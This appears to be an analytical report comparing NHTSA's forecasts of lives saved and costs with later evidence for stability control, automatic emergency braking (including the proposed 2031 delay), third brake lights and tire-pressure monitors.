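The low forecast is cautious. The agency's statisticians had estimated that stability control cut fatal collisions caused by cars by 19 percent, but the agency counted no benefit because the result was not statistically significant. Using the 19 percent estimate would have added about 1,400 lives saved. The low forecast also assumes that light trucks benefit no more than cars, although they roll over more easily.

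To find the effect of the rule, NHTSA had to estimate how many vehicles would have stability control without one. In the summer of 2006 it asked seven manufacturers for their production plans and assumed that the others would stay at their current rates. On that basis, 65 percent of cars and 77 percent of light trucks would have it in model year 2011, or 71 percent of all new vehicles. The agency assumed that the share would then stop rising. The low forecast for the rule was therefore:

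Cars: 7,717 × (1 − 0.65) × 0.35 ≈ 945

Light trucks: 7,480 × (1 − 0.77) × 0.35 ≈ 602

That makes 1,547 lives a year, and the same steps with the high rates give 2,534.

NHTSA's contractor took apart the systems of about ten models to estimate their cost. In 2005 dollars, stability control cost $111 per vehicle and antilock brakes another $368. The average cost per vehicle was $58, because 71 percent of vehicles would need neither added and 22 percent would need only stability control. For 17 million vehicles a year, the total was $985 million, of which about $445 million was for antilock brakes on the 7 percent of vehicles that lacked them. NHTSA valued a prevented death at $3.75 million, and even at its low estimate the benefits exceeded the costs by $5.6 billion.

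### Lives saved by 2015

The rule took full effect in September 2011. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) estimates that the technology saved 896 lives in 2011, 1,225 in 2012, 1,380 in 2013, 1,575 in 2014 and 1,949 in 2015. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's note *Life-saving benefits of ESC continue to accrue* (2016) gives a figure of 682 for 2010.

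As it does for other devices, the agency works backward from the deaths in vehicles that had the system. If it prevents a share E of deaths and F people still died, then it saved F × E ÷ (1 − E). In 2015, 1,411 people died in single-vehicle crashes in cars with stability control as standard, and 861 in light trucks. The effectiveness rates come from an update that Kahane published in 2014, which found 37.8 percent for cars and 55.9 percent for light trucks:

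Cars: 1,411 × 0.378 ÷ 0.622 ≈ 857

Light trucks: 861 × 0.559 ÷ 0.441 ≈ 1,091

Kahane's rate for cars is slightly higher than the forecast's 35 percent. His rate for light trucks is well above the forecast's low assumption and below its high one. With his rates in the table above, stability control in every vehicle would have saved about 7,100 of the people who died in single-vehicle crashes in 2005, which is within the forecast range of 5,319 to 7,713 for those crashes alone.

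NHTSA leaves collisions between vehicles out of its count of lives saved because the samples are small. IIHS estimates that stability control cuts the risk of a fatal multiple-vehicle crash by 20 percent. Applying that rate to the 12,483 deaths in the collisions the forecast counted would add about 2,500 lives saved and bring the total to about 9,600, almost exactly the high forecast. The match is partly luck, because the IIHS estimate covers all fatal multiple-vehicle crashes, while the forecast counted only those in which stability control in the at-fault vehicle might have helped.

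The evidence on rollovers is less favorable to the forecast. *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (Webb, 2025) examined police-reported crashes of all severities from 2013 to 2015, using 136 models that had switched to the system. Vehicles with stability control were 47.7 percent less likely to be in a single-vehicle crash that began with a rollover, compared with 2007 estimates of 71 percent for cars and 84 percent for light trucks. Webb also reports that the odds of such a crash were 51.6 percent lower, but the published coefficient implies a 48.4 percent reduction.

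Webb cautions that the methods differ too much from those of earlier studies for a direct comparison. One difference is that Webb measured risk among vehicles that had been in a crash. If stability control also prevents other crashes, fewer equipped vehicles enter the comparison, which makes the system look less effective than it is. NHTSA estimated in 2007 that stability control prevents 8 to 13 percent of all crashes, and correcting for that would raise Webb's figure only to between 52 and 55 percent. For fatal rollovers, IIHS found reductions of 72 percent for cars and 75 percent for sport utility vehicles, compared with forecasts of 69 and 88 percent.

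A lower rollover rate would not change the totals of 5,319 and 9,611, because NHTSA calculated them from its rates for all single-vehicle crashes. It would reduce the agency's separate forecast that the rule would prevent 33,001 to 36,420 rollover injuries a year.

### Scaling the 2015 figure

The 1,949 lives saved in 2015 aren't directly comparable with NHTSA's forecast of 1,547 to 2,534 for the rule, though they fall near the middle of that range. The forecast covers only lives saved because of the rule once all vehicles have stability control. The 1,949 includes lives saved by systems that manufacturers installed voluntarily, at a time when many vehicles still had no stability control.

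The forecast of 5,319 to 9,611 for the system as a whole includes voluntary equipment, but it also assumes that every vehicle has stability control. NHTSA calculated that vehicles built with stability control since model year 2006 made up 46.5 percent of registered vehicles in 2014. That share had grown by about seven percentage points in each of the previous three years, so it was probably about 53 percent in 2015. Both shares are approximate because the agency could not subtract scrapped vehicles or add equipped ones from before 2006.

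Dividing 1,949 by 0.53 is not a reliable way to estimate the lives saved with a full fleet. It gives about 3,700, far below even the low forecast, but the 53 percent includes vehicles whose buyers paid for stability control as an option. The 1,949 leaves those vehicles out because a crashed car's identification number does not show whether it had the optional equipment. A group of vehicles can also have a larger or smaller share of crashes than of registrations, since old and new cars tend to have different drivers.

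Scaling by deaths avoids both problems. In 2015, 2,272 people died in single-vehicle crashes of the relevant kind in vehicles with stability control as standard. They were 23.2 percent of all deaths in such crashes, which implies a total of 9,793. Another 1,351 died in vehicles that offered stability control as an option, and the remaining 6,170 in vehicles without it. Stability control in every vehicle would have saved the people it already saved, plus a share of those who died without it. That share is 46.7 percent if Kahane's two rates are weighted by 2005 deaths in cars and light trucks.

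If none of the vehicles with the option had it: 1,949 + (6,170 + 1,351) × 0.467 ≈ 5,460

If all of them had it: 1,949 + 1,113 + 6,170 × 0.467 ≈ 5,940

The 1,113 is the number of lives the system would have saved in the vehicles with the option, calculated with the same formula.

The forecast also needs adjusting because recorded deaths in single-vehicle crashes fell 36 percent between 2005 and 2015, from 15,197 to 9,793. Stability control caused part of that fall, and adding back the lives it saved leaves a drop of 15 to 23 percent. The table shows the forecast reduced by that much and leaves out collisions between vehicles, which the 2015 figure does not cover.

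| Single-vehicle crashes in 2015 | If no optional system was fitted | If every optional system was fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths without any stability control | 11,742 | 12,855 |
| Low forecast, scaled | 4,110 | 4,500 |
| Lives saved in a full fleet, at measured effectiveness | 5,460 | 5,940 |
| High forecast, scaled | 5,960 | 6,520 |

In both cases the low forecast was about 25 percent too low and the high forecast about 10 percent too high. This test is weaker than it looks because NHTSA calculates lives saved from an effectiveness rate. When the fleet and the number of deaths are the same on both sides, the test only compares that rate, 46.7 percent, with the forecast of 35 to 51 percent.

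The effectiveness rates are unsettled. Before Kahane's update, the agency estimated 55 percent for cars and 50 percent for light trucks. Applying those rates to the same 2,272 deaths would give 2,586 lives saved in 2015, a third more than the published number. The full-fleet estimate, based on the 2005 deaths, would rise proportionally less, from 7,100 to about 8,000, which is slightly above the forecast's high figure for single-vehicle crashes.

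The annual number should keep rising for some time. IIHS cites a prediction that stability control will not be standard or optional on 95 percent of registered vehicles until 2032.

### What the equipment cost

Later estimates suggest that stability control became cheaper than NHTSA forecast, but they don't test the forecast independently, because Simons started from the same teardowns of model-year 2005 systems. He converted the $111 into 2019 dollars, which gives $143, then assumed that the cost fell as production grew and arrived at $115 for 2012 and $103 for 2019. For stability control and antilock brakes together, his method gives a fall from $615 to $505. If he is right, the forecast for the two systems was about 20 percent too high for a 2019 vehicle. There was already some sign of falling costs in the teardowns, where some new control units that ran both systems cost less than older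 ones that ran only antilock brakes.

The estimates of what the rule cost differ much more. For model year 2012, Simons attributes $192 per car and $81 per light truck to the rule, including antilock brakes. The forecast, also in 2019 dollars, was $116 and $38. His unit costs are lower than NHTSA's, so the difference comes entirely from the baseline. Following NHTSA's usual convention, he holds the share of vehicles equipped voluntarily at its model year 2007 level, 20 percent of cars and 49 percent of light trucks. The forecast used the 65 and 77 percent that carmakers planned for 2011.

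### How much the rule itself added

Carmakers' actual installation rates, as Simons reports them, can be set beside the plans that NHTSA used:

| Model year | Cars, planned | Cars, actual | Light trucks, planned | Light trucks, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 29% | 20% | 54% | 49% |
| 2008 | 36% | 30% | 64% | 62% |
| 2009 | 44% | 36% | 72% | 82% |
| 2010 | 52% | 75% | 74% | 88% |
| 2011 | 65% | 89% | 77% | 94% |

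The rule required manufacturers to fit stability control to 55 percent of their vehicles in model year 2009, 75 percent in 2010 and 95 percent in 2011. The share of cars with stability control was behind the plans in 2007 and 2008 but far ahead of them by 2010, which suggests that the rule sped up installation, especially in cars. Sources disagree on the 2009 share for cars, which NHTSA gives as 47 percent. These figures do not show what share of vehicles would eventually have had stability control without a rule, because after April 2007 every manufacturer was working toward a legal deadline.

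NHTSA acknowledged that manufacturers' plans might already reflect Congress's 2005 order. If so, manufacturers would have voluntarily installed the system in fewer than 71 percent of vehicles, and the agency gave its rule too little credit. The agency also noted that the voluntary share might have been higher, because stability control is worth far more than it costs and buyers might eventually have wanted it in nearly every vehicle. In that case, the rule only brought the benefit forward by some years.

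Using 2007 installation rates as the baseline, instead of the plans, would raise the rule's forecast benefit from 1,547–2,534 lives saved a year to 3,480–5,650. It would also raise the annual cost, at the forecast's own prices, from $985 million to about $2.1 billion. The cost per life saved would hardly change, falling from $390,000–$640,000 to $370,000–$600,000, because each additional vehicle adds to both the cost and the benefit. The choice of baseline therefore matters much more for the number of lives saved than for whether the rule was worthwhile.

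## What has automatic emergency braking shown so far?

Automatic emergency braking cuts rear-end crashes by about half, but it is too early to tell whether NHTSA's forecast for its mandate was accurate, because the mandate is not in force. The agency issued the rule in May 2024 and gave carmakers until September 2029 to comply. In November 2026 it proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. Only parts of the forecast can be checked now. Crash records show how well the systems already on the road work, and track tests show how far they fall short of the rule's requirements.

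Automatic emergency braking uses a camera, radar or both to monitor the road ahead. When the system detects an imminent crash, it warns the driver. If the driver does nothing, it applies the brakes, and if the driver brakes too gently, it adds force. Newer systems also react to pedestrians.

### The 2024 forecast

In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA expected the rule to save 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. The agency calculated these figures over the lifetime of one model year's vehicles, so they match an annual count only once every vehicle on the road complies.

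| | Rear-end crashes | Pedestrian crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant crashes a year, 2016–2019 | 1.12 million | 23,000 |
| Deaths in those crashes | 394 | 2,642 |
| Deaths the rule would avoid | 124 (31%) | 238 (9%) |
| Injuries in those crashes | 142,611 | 17,689 |
| Injuries the rule would avoid | 21,649 (15%) | 2,672 (15%) |

The percentages are the extra reduction NHTSA expected from requiring better systems than carmakers already fit. They are much lower than the effectiveness of automatic braking compared with no automatic braking.

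NHTSA defined the target population narrowly. Rear-end crashes involving light vehicles (cars, vans, sport utility vehicles and pickups) killed 1,798 people in 2019. The agency counted only crashes in which one light vehicle, going straight ahead at less than 90 mph, hit the back of another, and those killed 394 people a year. It also left out pedestrians hit by turning vehicles, who were among the 6,272 pedestrians killed in crashes of all kinds in 2019. A system that helps in any of the excluded crashes would save more people than forecast, which is one reason to read NHTSA's figure of "at least 362" as a low estimate.

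The agency estimated the cost at $354 million a year in 2020 dollars, which GAO, the audit agency of Congress, reports as about $23 per vehicle. Software for every new vehicle accounts for $282 million, or about $18 each. The remaining $72 million would add a radar as a second sensor to the 5 percent of vehicles that lack the necessary hardware, at about $93 each.

NHTSA originally assumed that software alone would be enough to meet the rule. After commenters objected, it used its test data and a discussion with the parts supplier Bosch to estimate that 5 percent of vehicles would need an added radar. If every vehicle needed one, the total cost would rise to about $1.7 billion a year at the agency's own prices. The forecast benefits of $6.2 to $7.6 billion would still be about four times that cost, compared with 17 to 21 times the official cost estimate.

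The agency also compared four versions of the rule. It converted injuries into fractions of a death and added them to the lives saved to get "equivalent lives". The ranges reflect different discount rates for future benefits.

| Version of the rule | Equivalent lives saved a year | Net benefits, billions |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles ahead only | 314–388 | $3.40–4.28 |
| Also pedestrians in daylight | 384–473 | $4.23–5.30 |
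| Also pedestrians in darkness (chosen) | 517–638 | $5.82–7.26 |
| Also pedestrians when the vehicle is turning | 555–684 | $4.18–5.73 |

The requirement to detect pedestrians in the dark accounts for about a quarter of the equivalent lives. If carmakers could never meet it, NHTSA's figures indicate that the rule would still be worth having, but the forecast would be too high by roughly that amount. NHTSA had to issue a rule because Congress ordered it in 2021 to require automatic braking on all new passenger vehicles.

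### What carmakers had already promised

Most new cars had automatic braking before NHTSA wrote the rule, because manufacturers had voluntarily pledged to install it. In 2016, NHTSA and IIHS persuaded 20 manufacturers, with more than 99 percent of the American market, to make this pledge. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), each company promised to equip at least 95 percent of its vehicles up to 8,500 pounds by 2023 and of those up to 10,000 pounds by 2026.

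All 20 companies met the first deadline, and the five that sell vehicles between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds in the United States have since met the second. Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan finished before Stellantis. On December 2, 2026, IIHS reported that Stellantis had fitted the system to every vehicle of that weight that it built in the year to August 31. The pledge set no separate target for heavy pickups and vans, which made it easier to meet. A company could leave many of them without the system as long as 95 percent of its whole range had it.

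Unsurprisingly, this forecast came true, since the companies controlled their own installation rates. Predicting the effect on crashes was harder. When the pledge was announced, IIHS estimated that it would make automatic braking standard three years sooner than a federal rule could, preventing 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries in those three years. IIHS later raised its estimate to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries prevented by 2025.

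Whether the estimate of 28,000 was right depends on how many new vehicles would have had automatic braking without the pledge. If the system halves the 1.12 million relevant crashes, each percentage point of the fleet that has it prevents about 5,600 crashes a year. With 15 million new vehicles a year joining a fleet of 250 million, the pledge would have prevented 28,000 crashes in three years if it raised the share of new vehicles with automatic braking by nearly 20 percentage points. That increase is plausible, but carmakers were already adding the system before 2016 and might have fitted it widely anyway.

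The assumption about timing has held up less well. IIHS expected the pledge to come three years ahead of a federal rule. NHTSA gives the pledge's first deadline as September 1, 2022, which is seven years before the rule's original compliance date and nine years before the later date now proposed. IIHS therefore underestimated the pledge's lead, although a rule written in 2016 would probably have required much less than the one NHTSA issued in 2024.

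The difference between the pledge and the rule is large:

| | 2016 pledge | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Stop without contact from up to 50 mph, or 62 mph if the driver brakes too weakly |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Stop without contact in daylight and darkness |
| Share of vehicles | 95% of each company's vehicles | All |

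A car meets the pledge if it slows from 25 to 15 mph before hitting the car in front. NHTSA argued that this would do little to reduce serious injuries, because the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur in crashes above 25 mph.

### What crash records show

Many vehicles on the road do better than the pledge required. IIHS compared police-reported crashes of vehicles with automatic braking with those of similar vehicles without it, and found that the system cut front-to-rear crashes by 50 percent.

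The largest study comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data through MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. The carmakers supply each vehicle's equipment list, which removes the uncertainty about optional equipment that weakened the stability control estimates. PARTS matched about 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police crash reports. Like the stability control studies, it used crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind as the comparison.

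PARTS reported in January 2025 that automatic braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46 percent in model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 percent in model years 2021 to 2023. These estimates agree with IIHS's, which is reassuring because the two groups used different data and comparisons.

The effect on insurance claims is smaller. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* describes a study by the Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organization of IIHS, which found 13 percent fewer property damage claims for cars with basic automatic braking. The two results are compatible, because drivers also make claims for scrapes in parking lots and collisions at junctions. If rear-end crashes make up about a quarter of claims, halving them would reduce all claims by about 13 percent. Cars that also had pedestrian detection, lane-keeping and several other features had up to 39 percent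 fewer claims, but it is hard to tell from that figure how much braking alone contributed.

The evidence is weaker for deaths, and preventing deaths makes up almost half of the benefit NHTSA forecast. Only about one in 2,800 of the relevant rear-end crashes is fatal, so a study could find a large drop in crashes and still reveal little about deaths. Pedestrian crashes are fatal far more often, about one in nine in NHTSA's target population, and they account for two-thirds of the lives the agency expected the rule to save.

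Estimates of the effect on pedestrian crashes vary widely. In 2022, IIHS found that vehicles with pedestrian detection had 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes. PARTS found a reduction of only 9 percent, but its figure covers crashes with anyone outside a vehicle, including cyclists, whom some systems may not recognize.

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking is weakest in the dark. IIHS found no measurable benefit at night on unlit roads, and 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. A system that prevents a quarter of pedestrian crashes could therefore prevent a much smaller share of pedestrian deaths. AAA, the motorists' association, has since found that night performance had improved by 2025 but still varied widely between car models.

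This makes NHTSA's 9 percent reduction in pedestrian deaths look fairly cautious, if carmakers can build what the rule requires. If existing systems save nobody in the dark, and the rule made them work as well at night as IIHS found they do on average, deaths in the target population would fall by about 21 percent (0.77 × 27), more than twice the forecast. This calculation is rough because fatal crashes tend to happen at higher speeds, where stopping in time is harder.

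Pedestrian deaths have also begun to fall. They rose from 4,302 in 2010 to an estimated 7,345 in 2022, then dropped nearly 11 percent in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier, according to preliminary data from the Governors Highway Safety Association cited by Axios. The report mentions that automatic braking can help, but does not credit it with the drop. Fewer pedestrian deaths would leave fewer for the rule to prevent, as happened with airbags in the 1970s.

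Automatic braking can also cause harm if it stops a car for no reason and the car behind hits it. NHTSA's rule includes two tests for false activation, but the agency subtracted nothing for such crashes in its summary of benefits and costs. It is now asking the public for data on them. In 1984 it also subtracted nothing for children killed by airbags, but there is no sign so far that unnecessary braking kills people on a similar scale.

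### Why the baseline decides the result

The baseline for stability control was uncertain because it depended on how many vehicles would have had the system without a rule. Nearly every new vehicle already has automatic braking, so its baseline is uncertain because it depends on how good the system would have become without one.

NHTSA compared the rule with a scenario in which every new vehicle has automatic braking that meets no particular standard. It counted the cost of better software for every vehicle, which implies that none would have met the new standard without the rule. But carmakers have been improving the systems voluntarily. IIHS tests whether a car traveling at 70 km/h (43.5 mph) can stop for a stationary vehicle. The share of tested models that avoided a collision in every run rose from 10 percent for 2023 models to 56 percent for 2024 models.

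NHTSA forecast that the rule would prevent a further 15 percent of injuries in rear-end crashes. If existing systems prevent about half of those injuries, the same share as for crashes, compliant systems would have to prevent about two-thirds to meet that forecast. But PARTS found that the reduction in crashes grew by six percentage points between the oldest and newest models, with no federal standard in force. Another six points of voluntary improvement would remove roughly two-fifths of the gain that NHTSA credits to the rule.

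Unlike with stability control, an error in the baseline could also make the rule less cost-effective. If a carmaker improves its braking halfway to the new standard on its own, the rule has less benefit, but the carmaker may still have to pay for most of the software and testing. Even so, the benefits could be 17 times smaller than forecast and still cover the cost.

NHTSA had reasons to doubt that carmakers would fully adopt automatic emergency braking without a mandate. About 65 percent of new vehicles passed the tests for braking behind another car in its consumer rating program. Stability control and rear-view cameras had each reached only about 70 percent of vehicles while they were part of that program. The agency also expected buyers to care less about technology that protects pedestrians than about technology that protects the buyers themselves. The comparison with stability control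 is not strong, because improving software can be much cheaper than adding hardware, but the agency's expectation about buyers seems right.

### Forecasting when the technology would be ready

In 2024 NHTSA required a level of automatic emergency braking performance that almost no car could deliver. It called the rule "technology-forcing", meaning that carmakers would have to develop better systems to comply. Its forecast of 362 lives saved therefore depends on carmakers doing so by the deadline and at about the predicted cost. Earlier mandates hardly depended on such advances. In 2007, for example, NHTSA required a kind of stability control that many cars already had.

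The evidence available in 2024 was mixed. None of the vehicles in NHTSA's 2020 research met all the requirements. In later tests of 2023 models, one vehicle avoided contact at every speed and in every type of test for braking behind another car, though not in every run of the hardest test. NHTSA noted that this vehicle cost less than the market average and that its maker had not designed it to meet the rule. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, replied that one car passing some of the time does not show that a whole fleet can pass every time.

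After the final rule, the carmakers filed petitions, which NHTSA (2024) answered that November. They asked the agency to allow contact at up to 10 km/h and to pass a vehicle that succeeded in, for instance, five of seven runs. They pointed to the agency's own tests of three vehicles, in which the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 50 mph a car travels 11 feet in that time, which can decide whether it touches the target. A carmaker can allow for the variation by making the car brake earlier, but that raises the risk of stopping when there is no danger.

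NHTSA rejected both requests. It said that manufacturers control how much their vehicles vary, that every safety standard requires a margin for that variation, and that the rule lets manufacturers choose when their vehicles brake. It also cited the rapid improvement in IIHS test results as evidence that carmakers could comply by September 2029.

That last argument was weaker than it looked. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so stopping from 50 mph takes about 30 percent more road than stopping from the 43.5 mph of the IIHS test, and stopping from 62 mph takes twice as much. The system therefore has to recognize the hazard from farther away. Success at 43.5 mph in a single type of test did not prove that cars would soon do the same at higher speeds, and it gave no evidence about how they would handle pedestrians at night.

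Commenters had disagreed by years about how much time carmakers needed. NHTSA's own estimate has moved steadily toward that of the carmakers:

| Source | Time allowed after the final rule |
|---|---|
| Consumer Reports | 1 year, or 2 for pedestrians in darkness |
| NHTSA's 2023 proposal | 3 years, or 4 for the hardest pedestrian tests in darkness |
| NHTSA's 2024 rule | About 5 years (September 2029) |
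| Honda, Mitsubishi, Nissan and the Alliance | 7 years or more |
| NHTSA's 2026 proposal | About 7 years (September 2031) |

The agency had lengthened the period from 2023 to 2024 mainly to avoid forcing carmakers to redesign vehicles outside their normal product cycle, which would have raised the cost.

### The proposed delay

Harris, Cheatum and Brown, lawyers who follow vehicle regulation, recount the dispute between carmakers and the agency in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026). John Bozzella, president of the carmakers' Alliance, called the agency's November 2024 decision "disastrous" and said it would frustrate drivers, make vehicles more expensive and not really improve safety. The Alliance sued in January 2025. Three days later the new Trump administration told agencies to review recent rules, and in February the court put the case on hold. In March 2026 the Department of Transportation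 told the court it was preparing to give carmakers two more years to comply.

NHTSA published a proposal on November 24, 2026, to give carmakers two more years to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The proposal keeps the basic requirements but asks for evidence on whether carmakers can meet them and on the dangers of unexpected braking.

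The tests of 2025 models are weaker evidence than they seem. Carmakers had designed most of those vehicles before they knew the final requirements, and they had no legal reason to meet them four years early. A lawsuit and a government review that might weaken the rule also gave them a reason to limit spending. If they did, NHTSA's forecast of when the technology would be ready may have failed partly because companies doubted that the agency would hold them to the rule. The test results cannot distinguish that explanation from a technical limit.

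Safety groups called the delay unjustified. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) argues that an industry already fitting some form of automatic braking to 90 percent of new cars should be able to meet the rule in the remaining three years. It also finds the decision hard to reconcile with the department's efforts to speed up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking. The National Consumers League (2026) also objected. The 90 percent figure does not show whether the original date was realistic, because most of those systems were built to the pledge's much lower standard. The comparison with driverless cars is stronger, although those cars often carry sensors that cost far more than the $93 radar in NHTSA's estimate.

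A rough estimate from NHTSA's 2024 figures is that delaying the stricter systems by two model years would lead to up to 724 more deaths and about 48,600 more injuries over the lifetime of the affected vehicles, while saving carmakers and buyers $708 million. The actual increase in deaths and injuries would be smaller because some vehicles will meet the standard early. It would be smaller still if carmakers could not have made the systems work by 2029, because the 2024 forecast would then have included lives that the rule could not yet have saved.

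## How did forecasts fare for third brake lights, tire-pressure monitors and antilock brakes?

NHTSA forecast that a third brake light would prevent one-third of rear-end collisions, but over the long run it prevented about 4 percent. For tire-pressure monitors, the clearest error was in the cost, which was nearly twice the forecast. The agency never issued a separate requirement for antilock brakes on cars, because crash records from vehicles that already had them showed no net benefit. Like automatic braking, these devices are meant to prevent crashes, but they depend more on the driver, who has to notice a light, inflate a tire or keep pressing the brake pedal.

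### The third brake light

The third brake light sits in the middle of the car, usually above the other two, and comes on with them. It is close to where the following driver is already looking and hard to confuse with a tail light or turn signal. In tests it cut drivers' reaction time by 0.11 seconds, about the time a car at 50 mph takes to travel eight feet.

*An Evaluation of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps Based on 1987 Data* (Kahane, 1989) describes three trials that preceded the rule. Washington taxis with the extra light were hit from behind while braking 54 percent less often per million miles than those without it. The reduction was 53 percent for 2,500 telephone company cars in four regions and 51 percent for New York taxis. The light cannot help if the car in front isn't braking, as was the case in about a third of the trials' rear-end collisions. The reduction in all rear-end collisions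 was therefore about 35 percent, which NHTSA rounded down to 33 in its 1983 forecast. The rule applied to new cars from September 1985.

*The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps* (Kahane and Hertz, 1998) measured the lamps' effect using ten years of police records from eight states and the agency's usual comparison of cars built just before and just after the change. In Florida in 1987, for example, 1986 models had 7,161 rear impacts, compared with 7,667 expected from the record of 1985 models. The comparison needs a correction for age because newer cars have relatively more rear impacts than old ones. Without it, comparing 1986 models with 1980 models in the same data would suggest that the light increased rear impacts by 20 percent.

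| Period | Reduction in rear-end collisions |
|---|---|
| Trials before the rule | 34–36% |
| 1986 | 5.1% |
| 1987 | 8.5% |
| 1988 | 7.2% |
| 1989–1995 | 4.3% |

The margin of error for the last figure is 2.9 to 5.8 percent. *Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps* (Farmer, 1996) used insurance claims instead of police records and found a similar reduction of 5 percent in rear-end collisions from 1986 to 1991.

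The drop after 1987 is what researchers call a novelty effect: people respond strongly to an unfamiliar signal and less strongly once it is everywhere. Trials are poorly suited to detecting this, because almost none of the drivers behind the test cars had seen the light before. Some details fit the explanation. In 1987 the light worked better in pile-ups of three or more vehicles than in two-car collisions, perhaps because drivers noticed it through the windows of the car ahead. By 1989 to 1995 the pattern had reversed, with effectiveness of 2.5 percent in pile-ups and 5.5 percent in two-car collisions. Drivers may have learned to ignore a light two cars ahead, though taller vehicles and tinted glass may also have hidden it. Kahane notes that the question of whether drivers would get used to the light came up before the rule, and NHTSA planned repeated evaluations to find out.

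Novelty cannot explain the whole gap, however, because the measured effect was smaller in 1986, when the light was newest on the road, than in 1987. The trials were also small. Kahane and Hertz describe the 1,571 rear-damaged cars with the light in a 1987 evaluation as 15 times the field-test sample, which implies that the trials had only about a hundred such cars. Drivers in the trials reported their own crashes, most of them minor, while the later studies relied on police reports or insurance claims.

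The decline was less steady than it appears from NHTSA's first two evaluations, which found reductions of 15 and 11.3 percent. The second overcorrected for the age of the cars, and Kahane and Hertz say a better correction would have brought its estimate close to their own 8.5 percent.

### Why the light still paid for itself

NHTSA forecast the total benefits of third brake lights much more accurately than their effectiveness. In 1983 it expected the lights to prevent $434 million of damage a year. If that figure was in 1982 dollars, like the agency's cost estimate, it equals about $666 million in 1994 dollars. Kahane and Hertz estimated the actual saving at $655 million once every car and light truck has the light.

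That match is luck, because NHTSA's cautious assumptions of low damage per vehicle, few crashes and no effect in rural areas offset an effectiveness figure nearly eight times too high. If NHTSA had used its 33 percent effectiveness figure in Kahane and Hertz's method, it would have forecast about $5 billion. Its forecast of 40,000 injuries prevented a year was too low against a later estimate of 58,000 to 70,000, but the comparison is rough because the later estimate also covers light trucks and crashes not reported to the police.

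The third brake light cost $13.60 per vehicle over its lifetime (in 1994 dollars), more than the forecast of $6.34 to $10.37. At 15 million vehicles a year, that is $206 million, less than a third of the value of the damage avoided. A 1.4 percent reduction in rear-end collisions would have covered the cost, even without counting injuries. The light has had little or no effect on deaths because in most fatal rear-end collisions the vehicle in front was not braking, so the light was off.

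### Tire-pressure monitors

Congress ordered the rule on tire-pressure monitors in 2000, after treads separated from Firestone tires, many of them on Ford Explorers. By that September, regulators had received complaints involving 103 deaths. The final 2005 rule requires a warning when any tire is 25 percent or more below the recommended pressure.

A direct tire-pressure monitor has a pressure sensor and radio transmitter in each wheel, usually battery-powered. An indirect system uses the antilock brakes' wheel-speed sensors, since a soft tire has a smaller radius and turns faster than the others. Indirect systems are cheaper, but those then on sale could not detect all four tires losing air together. In 2003 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had required a warning for all four tires, which pushed carmakers toward direct systems.

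The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis Tire Pressure Monitoring System* (2005) forecast a net cost of $791 million to $1,479 million a year for the system it thought carmakers would choose, a direct one with a warning light. These figures are in 2001 dollars and cover the lifetime of 17 million new vehicles, with later costs discounted at 7 percent. The upper figure assumes that owners replace all four sensors when the batteries die, and the lower one assumes sensors without batteries. Mulholland estimated in 2020 that the true figure was $2,813 million. The whole difference comes from two inputs:

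| Cost per vehicle, 2001 dollars | 2005 forecast | Later estimate | Difference for 17 million vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $66.08 | $125.25 | $1,006 million |
| Maintenance, at most | $40.50 | $59.76 | $327 million |
| Time spent refilling tires, less savings on fuel, tires and crash damage | −$19.56 | −$19.56 | 0 |
| Net cost | $87.02 | $165.45 | $1,333 million |

The price of the equipment therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the gap. Mulholland took that price from teardown studies of passenger cars in an earlier edition of the cost report by Simons. The maintenance figure is weaker evidence, because it uses the median price of 159 replacement sensors listed on one retailer's website in 2018, whether or not anyone bought them. Even if no owner ever replaced a sensor, the later estimate would be about $1,800 million, more than twice the forecast of $791 million.

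NHTSA's *Preliminary Economic Assessment Tire Pressure Monitoring System* (2001) left maintenance out of the costs, although the sensors' batteries wear out while many cars are still on the road. The 2005 analysis included maintenance, but the compliance cost that GAO reported to Congress did not. That figure, $823 million to $1,188 million a year, matches the forecast for the equipment alone.

Even in the official forecast, the most likely tire-pressure monitoring system cost more than its benefits were worth. The department expected monitors to prevent 119 deaths and 8,373 injuries a year, which it counted as equivalent to 161 lives. It then valued a life at $3.5 million, so costs exceeded benefits by $226 million to $915 million. The cost per equivalent life was $4.9 million to $9.2 million, or $11 million to $17.5 million with Mulholland's inputs. Today's official value of a life is about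 $8 million in 2001 dollars, so benefits would exceed costs under some of the 2005 cost estimates but none of the later ones.

### Did the monitors save lives?

Tire-pressure monitors get people to fill their tires. NHTSA surveyed vehicles in 2010 and 2011 and found that direct systems reduced severe underinflation by 55.6 percent. It also estimated that the monitors saved $511 million of fuel in 2011. That is more than the fuel savings the department had forecast for a model year's lifetime, although the two figures cover different groups of vehicles and gasoline had become much more expensive. Neither result shows how many crashes the monitors prevented, which the agency left to later research.

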